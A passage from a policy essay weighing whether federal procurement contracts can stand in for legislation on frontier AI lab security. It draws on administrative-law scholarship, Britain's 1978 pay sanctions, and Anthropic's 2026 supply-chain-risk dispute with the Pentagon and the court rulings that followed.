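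The weaker version also requires that contracts give way once a general law passes. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its agreements with several savings institutions. Regulators had let the institutions use favorable accounting in return for taking over failing rivals, and Congress later withdrew that permission. Freeman thought the decision might expose the government to more claims when it went back on regulatory deals, but Seidenfeld thought most of the justices would still excuse the government where a new rule mainly affects people other than its contractors. If he is right, a security law for all frontier developers would probably not put the government in breach of its existing AI contracts.

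### Knowledge and consent

The government knows things about attackers that a lab does not, because its intelligence agencies track the foreign intelligence services that might try to steal model weights. Under Executive Order 14409, it will also use classified tests to decide which models count as advanced. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

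The government and the lab each have part of the knowledge that good security requires. Seidenfeld describes a similar division in workplace safety, where the regulator may know more about applying the standards and searching for violations, while the operator knows its own plant. A lab knows where it keeps copies of its weights and which employees can reach them, but it may not know which of those employees a foreign intelligence service has approached. A classified contract gives the government and the lab a lawful way to exchange this information. It may also help with staff vetting, a problem that the draft *SL5 Standard* left open. A statute that only ordered labs to be secure would do neither.

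Still, the government's knowledge is a reason to involve the government, which a statute could also do. Gottheimer uses the point to argue for a law that would cover developers with or without contracts. The Defense Department may also know less than the argument assumes. In his letter, Banks asked it to find out what counterintelligence measures the labs have and which assets they consider most sensitive. He also asked what extra money and staff the department would need, which suggests he doubts it has enough now.

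Another argument is that companies comply more willingly with terms they have bargained over. Some evidence comes from regulatory negotiation, in which an agency and the affected groups draft a rule together. Participants typically promise not to challenge a rule they have agreed to. Freeman cites research in which participants reported learning more and being more satisfied than those in ordinary rulemaking. This evidence is self-reported, and another legal scholar, Cary Coglianese, argued that regulatory negotiation had failed to deliver its promised benefits.

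The evidence also applies much better to some federal contracts than to others. The Defense Department and a lab can negotiate an other transaction agreement line by line, but a standard clause leaves less room for negotiation. Labs can influence such a clause by commenting on drafts, and GSA's final text was milder than its earlier drafts. The terms that companies accept willingly may require little of them.

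### Contract as a means of accountability

*The Private Role in Public Governance* (Freeman, 2000) provides the main theoretical support for regulation by contract, though it appeared long before anyone proposed regulating AI labs this way. Freeman argued that administrative law had concentrated too much on controlling agencies. She saw governing as a set of negotiated relationships between public and private bodies, with no single center of control. Accountability could therefore come from outside auditors, professional standards, a company's internal rules and its customers, as well as from the agency. She called the combined effect "aggregate accountability" and thought that enough overlapping checks could make an arrangement legitimate even without tight government control.

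Freeman argues in *The Contracting State* (2001) that the government can use contracts to apply its policies to private companies that an agency could not otherwise reach, for legal or political reasons. Washington already does something like this with the states, attaching conditions to federal grants on matters it could not regulate directly. An administration that has rejected licensing but still buys AI is in a similar position.

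Her most detailed example is the Texas Department of Criminal Justice's model contract for private prisons. The operator had to monitor itself under a department-approved plan and earn accreditation from the American Correctional Association, a professional body, within 18 months. It also had to carry insurance for civil rights claims and admit inspectors at any time. The association's standards were typically stricter than state or federal requirements, so Texas could hold private prisons to a higher standard than some public prisons met. A comparable AI contract might require a lab to pass an outside assessment at SL3 and let inspectors into the clusters that hold its weights.

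Freeman's optimism was conditional. Contracts would have to take on the duties that public law places on agencies, which she summarized as fairness, rationality and accountability. In practice, that could mean giving reasons for decisions, publishing the terms, offering a hearing before a penalty and letting outsiders take part in oversight. She wrote that detailed terms gave little assurance without enforcement, and suggested that nursing home residents might gain a right to sue under the contract if the government failed to enforce it. In the 2000 article, she had warned that some contracts would turn out to be "sweetheart deals". She concluded only that contracts could produce a net gain in accountability under the right conditions.

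Some of these conditions are hard to meet in AI security. An agency can publish and explain a contract clause, but publishing a lab's reports on its own weaknesses would help attackers. Public oversight would have to depend on congressional committees and inspectors with security clearances, with less of the outside scrutiny that Freeman valued.

Mark Seidenfeld, a professor of administrative law, replied in the same volume of the law review. He agreed that regulatory contracts were useful but thought Freeman had mistaken their purpose, which he saw as avoiding overly broad rules and giving each task to whoever can do it best. In his view, accountability comes from courts that make agencies explain themselves and from elected officials who oversee them. He feared that using contract law for accountability would hold agencies too strictly to their bargains and take away their freedom to adjust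 a program.

The two also disagreed about who should be able to enforce a contract. Freeman had written that ordinary purchases have no outside beneficiaries. Seidenfeld answered that if the Air Force buys a plane that falls short of its specifications, nearly every resident of the country is worse off. He still opposed letting beneficiaries sue, because the government needs a continuing relationship with its suppliers and lawsuits would make suppliers less open. He cited a survey of companies that audited their own environmental performance, in which 45 percent hesitated to expand the audits for fear that citizens or regulators would use the results against them.

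The same fear could affect how hard an AI lab looks for its own security failures. But under Seidenfeld's approach, the people whom stolen weights might harm would depend entirely on the agency to enforce the contract. He also considered procurement the easiest case for administrative law, reasoning that the government acts as an ordinary buyer. That description fits a purchase of office paper better than a purchase used to change how a lab guards property the agency is not buying.

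In *Achieving Contracting Goals and Recognizing Public Law Concerns*, part of a volume that Freeman co-edited, Kelman (2009) argued from a management standpoint that results depend on how officials run their contracts. Two agencies could use an identical security clause and get very different protection, because one sends skilled people to examine the lab and the other only files the lab's certificates. Freeman reached a similar conclusion about staff and money. She added that officials respond to what Congress asks them about, so if committees ask only about fraud and waste, contract managers will neglect everything else.

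### How a buyer's standard could spread

The stronger version requires the standards in contracts to reach companies that never sign one, and supporters expect the market to spread them. Crowell & Moring predicts that section 1513 will significantly affect AI security standards in the general market because defense purchasing is so large, and that it may help set de facto standards beyond national security.

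A security standard in federal contracts could spread beyond them in several ways. A lab that has built better defenses for one customer may find it cheaper to use them everywhere than to run two systems. A prime contractor may impose the clause on its suppliers. Banks and insurers may borrow the federal standard because they have no means of writing their own. Courts can also extend a standard's influence. Freeman notes that federal judges treated the American Correctional Association's manual as a leading resource in the prison reform cases of the 1960s and 1970s, although government purchasing was not the cause.

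Her closest example of purchasing power comes from health care. She cites a 1997 report estimating that state and local governments accounted for about 45 percent of health care purchasing, which gave them the potential to drive the market. She expected states to use this purchasing power to create demand for private accreditation of health plans. The federal government does not obviously have comparable buying power with AI labs. Each of the Defense Department's 2025 awards was capped at no more than a fifth of the research spending threshold in S. 5601.

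According to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, some companies accepted earlier defense security terms without investing enough to understand or meet them. Others built compliant systems early and gained a valuable competitive edge, and the firm expects something similar in the defense market for AI. This is evidence that contract terms can reward companies that take security seriously. It is weaker evidence that the terms would improve security across the industry, because companies that don't want defense sales have no reason to seek that edge.

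How far a security standard spreads beyond government work will also depend on which control the contract requires. A lab whose engineers handle every model cannot easily limit vetting to government work, but it can quite easily put a federal customer on separate servers and leave its other servers unchanged. A clause that covered the original weights and the people who can access them would therefore benefit those outside government more than one that covered only the government's copy.

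### What each version has to assume

The weaker version, which treats contracts as a stopgap until Congress passes a law, requires less from the contracts. It can succeed even if they improve security at only one or two leading labs, since there is currently no binding federal standard. But unlike the stronger version, it assumes that contract terms will not delay the law by persuading Congress that it has already dealt with the problem.

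| Premise | Stronger version | Weaker version | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs want federal business enough to accept demanding terms | True of every lab whose failure could seriously harm outsiders | True of some leading labs | Fact |
| Agencies can check security and will act on failures | True reliably and over the long term | True often enough to improve on voluntary measures | Fact |
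| Contract standards spread to companies that do not sign | Necessary unless every dangerous lab is a contractor | Helpful | Fact, though still a prediction |
| Agencies may lawfully set terms for a lab's own property | Necessary | Necessary | Law |
| Contract terms do not delay a general law | Unimportant | Necessary | Fact, though still a prediction |
| Officials and companies may settle rules of public safety between them | Acceptable permanently | Acceptable for a limited time | Political judgment |

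## The case against letting contracts stand in for law

Critics of regulation by contract mostly accept that a government may set terms for its suppliers, but they object when officials use those terms to settle questions that belong to a legislature. Lawyers developed this objection long before any army bought AI, first in Britain over wages and later in the United States over outsourcing. Parts of it apply directly to the security of a frontier lab, while others hardly apply.

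### Command and wealth

In *Regulation by Contract: The New Prerogative* (1979), the British legal scholar Terence Daintith distinguished two powers a government can use to get what it wants. *Imperium* is the power to command people by law and punish those who disobey. *Dominium* is the power to use its wealth, giving contracts, grants and loans only to those who cooperate. A British government needs an act of Parliament for most new commands, but much less authority to choose its suppliers. Ministers can therefore use spending to pursue a policy that Parliament has never enacted. The "prerogative" in the title refers to the powers that the Crown holds without any statute.

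Daintith (1982), in *Legal Analysis of Economic Policy*, explained that both powers change behavior by changing what it costs to follow or ignore government policy. A fine raises the cost of ignoring it, and so does the loss of a contract. Daintith also pointed out that companies break binding rules when doing so is profitable. This gives some help to supporters of contracts, since it means a security law would not guarantee secure labs. He also criticized fellow lawyers for studying how law restrains governments while neglecting how it helps them carry out policy. Even so, he thought governments' use of contracts to influence companies had been a serious constitutional problem well before the 1970s dispute that made it famous.

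### The British pay policy

That dispute grew out of the Labour government's fight against inflation, which had passed 26 percent a year in 1975. The government set limits on pay rises, at first with the agreement of the trade unions. The guideline was 10 percent for the year from August 1977 and 5 percent for the next. No statute required private employers to follow either figure. Ministers instead withheld contracts, export credit and industrial aid from companies that paid more.

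In February 1978 ministers announced a standard contract clause. The Conservative spokesman Geoffrey Howe told the House of Commons that it bound contractors to any incomes policy that ministers had put before Parliament in a government paper, whether or not Parliament had approved it (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1978). The clause applied to pay settlements going back to August 1977. A minister decided whether a company had broken the policy, and the minister's certificate was final. The clause also made contractors answer for their subcontractors, much like a modern flow-down term. A minister explained in Hansard's *Pay Policy Government Contracts* that a main contractor had to obtain promises of compliance from its major subcontractors.

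Howe argued that a penalty needs a clearly defined offence, legal authority, consistent application, notice to the accused and an independent hearing, and that the pay sanctions had none of these. High Speed Turnings, a company with about 30 employees, had learned from a journalist that it was on the government's blacklist. Ministers had taken no action against Ford when it settled at 12 percent the previous year.

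Denis Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, replied that taxpayers who kept to the guideline should not have to finance companies that broke it. He said discretion allowed ministers to take jobs into account. He also reported that only 385 of more than 32,000 pay settlements in two and a half years had exceeded the guidelines, and that employers had renegotiated 337 of those. These figures suggest that a government can get wide compliance without a statute, but they do not show how much the sanctions contributed, because the unions had formally endorsed the first two rounds. Howe also complained that employers were adding productivity payments, some of them bogus, on top of the permitted rise.

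The policy broke down over Ford. In November 1978 its workers accepted a 17 percent rise, according to History Workshop's *The Ford Strike of 1978 and the Winter of Discontent*, and the government imposed sanctions on the company. The Department of Employment would stop buying Ford's products except in exceptional circumstances, according to a written answer in Hansard (1978). The government's defense, in a speech reproduced by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, was that Ford was free to sell and the government was free to buy. That described Ford's position fairly, but it was less fair to an electrical contractor whose case Howe had raised in February, because the contractor depended on government work for over 65 percent of its business.

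On December 13 the Commons voted by 285 to 279 to condemn the sanctions. The resolution called them arbitrary and objected that they enforced a limit "which Parliament has not approved" (Hansard, 1978). The next day the prime minister, James Callaghan, announced that the government would no longer use such powers against private companies over pay (Hansard, *Government Policy*). He had called a vote of confidence, which his government won. Callaghan maintained that nobody had shown the sanctions to be unlawful or challenged them in court (Hansard, 1978). A resolution of one chamber was enough to end sanctions that ministers had started without a statute.

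Congress ordered the AI security standards in section 1513, whereas Parliament never passed a law telling ministers to enforce pay limits through contracts. A model's security is also more relevant to what the government is buying than a carmaker's wages are. Daintith's objection therefore applies less to section 1513 than to terms that start with an executive memo, such as the "any lawful use" language. It still applies to section 1513 in part, because Congress left the Secretary of Defense to decide how much protection to require.

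Howe accepted one kind of regulation by contract. Since 1891, resolutions of the Commons had required government contractors to pay fair wages, and he thought this acceptable because Parliament had approved the rule and companies had an independent appeal. An AI security clause with both features would answer much of his criticism, but not a complaint recorded in Hansard's *Pay Policy*. A member of Parliament said there that the sanctions hurt weak companies that needed government help, while profitable companies that did not need it escaped. Security terms would have the same weakness if the labs with the most dangerous models were the ones that least needed federal money.

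### Outsourced government

American lawyers came to the subject through outsourcing. *Government by Contract* (2009), edited by Jody Freeman and the legal scholar Martha Minow, collects essays on private companies that do public work, including Kelman's chapter on contract management. One worry in this literature, as in Freeman's earlier work, is that contractors use public power without an agency's duties. Another is that an agency that outsources too much of its work loses the people who could supervise the contractors.

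The worry about private companies exercising public power mostly does not apply to a lab guarding its own servers. Unlike a private prison, a lab that restricts access to its model weights exercises no power over citizens. The worry would apply if the government relied on private assessors, as CMMC partly does, to decide which labs were secure enough, because the assessors would then be doing a regulator's job.

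The worry about lost expertise applies fully here, because officials who cannot judge a lab's defenses will have to accept what the lab or its assessor reports. Supporters of contracts can rightly answer that a new regulator would need the same scarce experts, and that passing a law does not produce them. But a security regulator would at least hire and promote people for finding weaknesses. Contracting staff have to get a product delivered, and may get little credit for finding a problem that delays the purchase.

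### Contracts as workarounds

In *Privatization's Pretensions* (2010), law professor Jon Michaels argued that officials sometimes present a contract as a way to save money or improve a service when they want a policy that they could not easily get openly. He called such contracts "workarounds". For example, an agency that faces legal limits on collecting personal data might buy the data from a commercial broker and describe the deal as ordinary purchasing. Legislators and courts would then have less chance to stop the change in policy.

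Michaels was writing about work that the government hands to contractors, and his charge of pretence is hard to apply to Section 1513, which is openly about security and isn't disguised as a cost saving. The charge fits the "unbiased AI" terms better, because a law requiring every chatbot in the country to be ideologically neutral would face serious free speech objections, and attaching the requirement to a purchase is much easier. But the administration has been open about its purpose there too.

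The sound part of the argument is that contracts can be used to bypass the legislature. Suppose an agency refused to buy anything from a lab unless officials had approved all the lab's models, including those the agency did not want. For a lab that depended on federal business, this would amount to mandatory licensing, which Executive Order 14409 does not authorize.

Freeman had counted this kind of reach as an advantage of contracts. She and Michaels differ mainly over how to interpret a legislature's failure to act. Officials who regulate companies through contracts are overriding the legislature if it chose to leave those companies alone, but they are filling a gap if it simply has not dealt with the matter. Congress has passed no general security law for AI labs, but section 1513 shows that it does not object to binding some of them. A security clause for defense suppliers is therefore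 easy to justify, while one designed to control the whole industry would be harder to justify.

### The buyer as interpreter

Tillipman applied the older criticism to AI in March 2026, calling regulation by contract flexible but "profoundly inadequate." She was writing about agreements in which a lab tries to limit what the military may do with AI. Security clauses are meant to restrict the lab instead, so her arguments need some adjustment before they apply.

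Tillipman's main example is OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department, which the two sides negotiated in a few days. It allowed any lawful use and referred to existing law and policy for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced new language on social media, under which the system would not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. Tillipman noted that the government would be the first to interpret those laws, and often the only one to do so when it mattered. The word "intentionally" might also allow the system to produce information about Americans as a by-product of another task.

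Officials who wanted better protection could read a phrase like "adequate safeguards" in a security clause strictly, and a lab that needed the contract would probably go along. But officials could also read it loosely or agree to drop it, and the people at risk from stolen weights would have no say. The OpenAI episode shows how quickly two parties can rewrite their terms. Outside pressure made those terms stricter, but only because OpenAI had published some of them.

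Tillipman's argument about late remedies is even stronger for security. A company that believes the government has misused its model can start a dispute or withdraw the technology, but by then the misuse has happened. If a company's model weights are stolen, the government can cancel the contract or sue, but neither step recovers the weights.

The best reply is that laws also punish people after the event. Inspection and good engineering prevent theft, and a contract can require both. Tillipman herself suggests that OpenAI's technical safeguards may protect more than its contract language, because they can block a forbidden use as it happens. For model weights, a clause that requires an isolated network should protect more than one that requires reasonable care. But someone in the government has to insist on the stricter clause. Tillipman observes that the administration is cutting many standard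 requirements from the procurement rulebook, so more now depends on what each official can negotiate.

Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions. Someone could agree with her and still want a security clause as a stopgap. Her argument is strongest against the view that the clause would be enough.

### Two presumptions about the buyer

The British government also tried to manage AI without a general AI law. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, examined how it relied on purchase terms to control the AI that public bodies use. He called this a "regulatory hallucination", by analogy with a chatbot that gives a plausible but wrong answer with great confidence. In his view the approach rests on two presumptions that often fail for digital technology:

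- **The public buyer is in a stronger position than the company.** He rejects this because the buyer has to discipline the technology company and the public body that will use the AI at the same time.
- **The buyer makes the rules and the company follows them.** He rejects this because buyers depend on standards led by industry. The company also has the upper hand in setting the contract's benchmarks, and it controls the self-assessments that follow.

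The objection to the buyer's stronger position applies only partly here. Sanchez-Graells was concerned with how public bodies use AI, whereas a clause about guarding model weights mainly has to constrain the lab. The Defense Department is also a far larger and more expert buyer than most British public bodies. But the department would have to police itself in one respect, by refusing to waive the clause when it badly wanted a model.

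The objection about who makes the rules is more troubling. Phrases such as "best efforts" and "commercially reasonable" in GSA's AI clause let the company judge first how much is enough, and so does self-assessment under CMMC. But the government wrote most of the standards that section 1513 directs the department to build on. The department is more likely to depend on the labs for measures specific to model weights, because the labs have the most practical experience running the models.

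Sanchez-Graells proposed an independent authority to protect individual rights and collective interests. An American version for security might write the standard and check the labs, while agencies refused to buy from any lab that failed. *Regulation and contracts for utility services (2003)* offers some support for this combination. It examined Britain's troubled reliance on franchise contracts for railways and electricity in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and conjectured that contracts and regulation work better together than as substitutes, because a regulator makes better and simpler contracts possible. The comparison should not carry much weight, since frontier labs differ from railways. But if the conjecture holds for AI, contracts will work best where a regulator already exists and worst where the government uses them because it has no regulator.

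### A buyer in a hurry

The Defense Department has a conflict of interest because it must write and apply the security standard while trying to get AI into use as fast as possible. Hegseth's strategy memo says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." If a lab needs six months to move a model onto an isolated network, an official who requires the move may have to wait six months for the model.

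Competition between labs could make this worse. Tillipman quotes Altman telling his staff that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. Altman was talking about limits on use, but a lab could also compete for contracts by offering faster delivery with fewer security conditions. Competition could instead improve security if the Pentagon gave it real weight when choosing a supplier.

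The department may also come to depend on a supplier too heavily to punish it. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tillipman, commanders relied on Claude so much that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw access. A threat to drop a lab for poor security is not credible if the military cannot work without its model. British ministers faced a milder version of this problem in the 1970s. They judged that Otis Elevator had broken the pay policy, but gave it a subsidy anyway because unemployment near its factory was high.

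Sanchez-Graells identified a related weakness in a 2023 draft US policy on federal use of AI. Agencies could waive safeguards that created "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations," and it was unclear when OMB could object. He also argued that a system's future users should not review it, because wanting to use it could bias them. Yet he thought the draft's purchasing requirements were well targeted and would do a lot of good if agencies followed them.

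Supporters of contracts can reasonably answer that the department has a stronger reason to care about security than a regulator with nothing at stake. The department is itself a likely victim of theft, since an enemy with the weights could study a model that American forces rely on. Independent regulators also come under pressure from presidents and industry to move faster.

This answer is convincing for the models the department uses but weaker for a lab's other models, whose theft might mainly harm people outside the military. Congress could reduce the conflict by having a separate body set the standard and approve any waivers. The National Security Agency has the expertise, but choosing it would only partly solve the problem because it belongs to the Defense Department.

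### The trap as a chain of steps

The most important objection for anyone who sees contracts as a stopgap is that they could become a trap. On this view, security terms in contracts would delay the general law that is supposed to replace them. The claim is hard to test in that form, but it can be broken into steps:

1. **Contract terms take effect at some leading labs.** If agencies never write or enforce a security clause, there is nothing for Congress to mistake for a solution.
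2. **The terms ease the pressure for a law.** Legislators and the public come to think that someone is dealing with the problem. If this is right, support for a general law should weaken after a clause takes effect, and opponents of the law should cite the clause as a reason not to pass it.
3. **The pressure fades and does not return.** Attention moves to other subjects, and labs that already comply see no benefit in a statute. The step fails if a major theft revives the demand for a law, or if those labs lobby to have their competitors bound by the same rules.
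4. **The gap stays.** Labs that do not sell to the government remain free of any binding rule, as do models that the clauses do not cover. The step fails if banks, insurers or other customers impose the same standard on everyone.
5. **Congress would otherwise have acted sooner.** Without this step, the contracts did not cause the delay.

The hardest part of this argument is establishing what Congress would have done without the contracts. A long delay in passing a law is weak evidence that contracts caused it, because Congress often fails to act on technology for unrelated reasons. Better evidence would come from a similar field where contract rules came first, or from lawmakers who changed their position because of a contract clause.

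Contracts could also increase the pressure for a law. A security clause might show that the measures are affordable, give people practice in checking them and provide a text for Congress to copy. If the clause were demanding, labs that had paid to meet it would have a commercial reason to support a law that imposed the same cost on their rivals. A mild clause would give them little reason to lobby, but it might still let officials claim that they had acted.

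If the trap claim is right, Congress might put off a law because the contract terms exist, and a later administration could then withdraw the terms, leaving the country with neither. A government can drop such measures quickly, as Callaghan did when he gave up his sanctions the day after he lost the vote.

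## Whether AI labs need the government's business

A security clause only works on a company that wants the contract. Anthropic is the best available test case, because much of its financial record is now public and it has already lost the Defense Department's business. Federal sales make up so little of its revenue that the money alone would not persuade it to accept an expensive security requirement. The government can also pressure a lab through its customers and suppliers, and by damaging its reputation. It did so to Anthropic in 2026, in a dispute about limits on military use, and Anthropic kept the limits.

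### What the contracts are worth

Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Defense Department had a ceiling of $200 million, or an average of $100 million a year. That was about 1 percent of the company's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at the end of 2025, which was about $9 billion. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that the run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, which would reduce the share to about 0.15 percent.

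Both numbers in this calculation are uncertain. A ceiling is the most the department may pay, and it may have spent far less. Run rates are unaudited, and they are a poor guide to full-year revenue for a company growing this fast.

Later figures support the same conclusion. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed publicly to list its shares. The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $33 billion for the first nine months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, which suggests that Reuters' source was about right.

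| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Amount per year | Share that $100 million would be |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.1% |
| First nine months of 2026, scaled to a year | $44 billion | 0.23% |
| Reported run rate, July 2026 | $65 billion | 0.15% |
| Third quarter of 2026, scaled to a year | $67 billion | 0.15% |

Anthropic says contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That figure may leave out sales that reach agencies through companies such as Palantir. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Those customers paid an average of about $1.65 billion each, roughly 22 times the most Anthropic could have earned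 from the defense agreement over the same period. Any of them would have more commercial influence over Anthropic's security than the Pentagon, though they have less reason to worry about thefts that harm strangers.

The profit at stake is even smaller. thezvi gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the third quarter. At that margin, a defense agreement that paid its full ceiling would yield about $11 million a year in profit. A lab that considered only this profit would refuse any security requirement that cost more. A requirement might add almost no cost if the lab already planned to meet it, but it could add a very large one if it delayed commercial products. In the third quarter Anthropic took in about $183 million a day, nearly twice what the agreement could pay in a year.

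In 2025, GSA arranged for agencies to license products from several leading labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for $1 or less per agency, so a lab would lose almost no revenue if GSA canceled its license. But the labs presumably hope to benefit in other ways, such as by selling at full price later or by getting many federal employees used to their software. GSA's leverage depends on how much a lab values those prospects.

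Anthropic's figures don't apply to every lab. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, told investors that strong relationships with government agencies are critical to its business, Mint reports. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell the government cloud services as well as AI. Companies like these might accept a costly AI security clause to protect their other federal sales, even if the AI contract lost money. The government's purchasing power is therefore likely to be greater over labs inside large federal contractors than over independent labs.

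### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, and in September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses," according to a court petition by Anthropic summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

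Hegseth's January 2026 memo, which made "any lawful use" a standard term, turned this disagreement into a conflict with department-wide policy. The memo also told officials to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads that instruction as covering a model's built-in safeguards as well as contract wording. Anthropic still refused to give up its last two limits. It said publicly that operational decisions belonged to the military and that the limits concerned only broad areas of use.

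On February 27, 2026, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. The government had never imposed this penalty on an American company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

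Hegseth went further in his post on X, declaring that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic (Noury, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, 2026). Axios pointed out in *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) that, taken literally, this would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive.

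The formal orders were narrower. On March 3 Hegseth made a determination under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. Hegseth also designated the company under a second statute, section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces.

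OpenAI had announced a deal within hours of Hegseth's post. On May 1 the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and it added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The companies would put their AI on networks that handle classified data, for "lawful operational use". The department did not immediately answer Noury's question about the agreements' financial terms, so their value cannot be added to the arithmetic above.

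Replacing Claude took longer than the 180 days the original order allowed. By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models, Fortune (2026) reported. The deadline passed around the beginning of September, and on September 11 the department was still preparing to move the last classified work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent (2026).

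Meanwhile the White House had reopened talks with Anthropic. The government was still trying to get rid of the company's older models, but it wanted the new one, Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on April 17, after the company announced the model. Trump then told CNBC that a deal was "possible."

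### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation and Trump's directive in a federal court in California, and the FASCSA designation in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On August 27 the California court set aside the section 3252 designation. That statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the court held that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit the definition.

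Judge Rita Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The case depended on the statute's definition of a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that this training manipulates the product, whatever the company's motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority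 said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, since section 3252 does require a bad motive.

Although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter its special version of Claude after delivery, the court considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder step was reasonably available, because a complete break would avoid a slow review of every system that used Claude. The D.C. judges disagreed with Lin on free speech. They attributed the exclusion to the contract dispute and noted that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy.

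Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should be interpreted in light of the hostile and deceptive acts listed beside it. Otherwise, she warned, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. According to National Law Review, the majority's reading could also cover ordinary business practices, such as sending software updates or cutting off a customer who has not paid.

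Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on it by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

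Anthropic remains shut out of defense work for now, because the government needed only one of its two designations to survive. The D.C. ruling does not bar the company from other federal work. In December 2026, Anthropic began offering Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud region for US government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

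### Leverage beyond revenue

The dispute is also evidence of how the government can influence a lab without paying it much, for example through government contractors. A standard FAR clause, 52.204-30, forbids contractors to supply or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether this covers a payroll tool built on Claude, or software that the same employees use for military and civilian customers. National Law Review expects some contractors to settle the question by removing Anthropic's products altogether.

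Companies further from the Pentagon can be affected too. Figma, a maker of design software, told investors in May that the dispute could hurt its federal sales because it had built its AI features on Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). A business like Figma might drop a lab that failed a federal security standard, or press it to improve. The lab would then risk losing contractors as customers, as well as agencies.

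An ordinary flow-down clause in a cloud company's government contract would not apply to a lab that rents the company's servers for its own training, even though the lab cannot train or run its models without computing power. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and SpaceX all sell computing power to Anthropic, and all of them (Alphabet through Google) signed the May agreements. But flow-down clauses pass contract terms to suppliers, and Anthropic is Amazon's customer when it rents servers for training.

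The government could instead require a cloud company to protect any frontier model weights it stores, whoever owns them. This would improve the security of the building and the hardware, but not the lab's control over its own employees. Amazon would also have reason to resist terms that drove a customer away. Muppidi and Hirsch describe a $110 billion deal between Anthropic and Amazon that lasts until 2036, worth about $11 billion a year.

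Labs have reasons to want classified work beyond its share of their revenue. A lab with access to classified networks is well placed to win later contracts, and the 2025 budget law set aside a large sum for military AI and offensive cyber operations. *Pentagon strikes deals with 8 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) suggests that the Pentagon's deals with so many rivals could give the administration leverage over Anthropic. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

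The Pentagon's leverage over an AI lab depends partly on how many other suppliers it has. Until early 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, so removing it would have hurt the military as much as Anthropic. With eight approved companies, the department can exclude one over poor security and keep working. The May agreements have therefore probably given the department more leverage in future negotiations about security, although it made them for other reasons.

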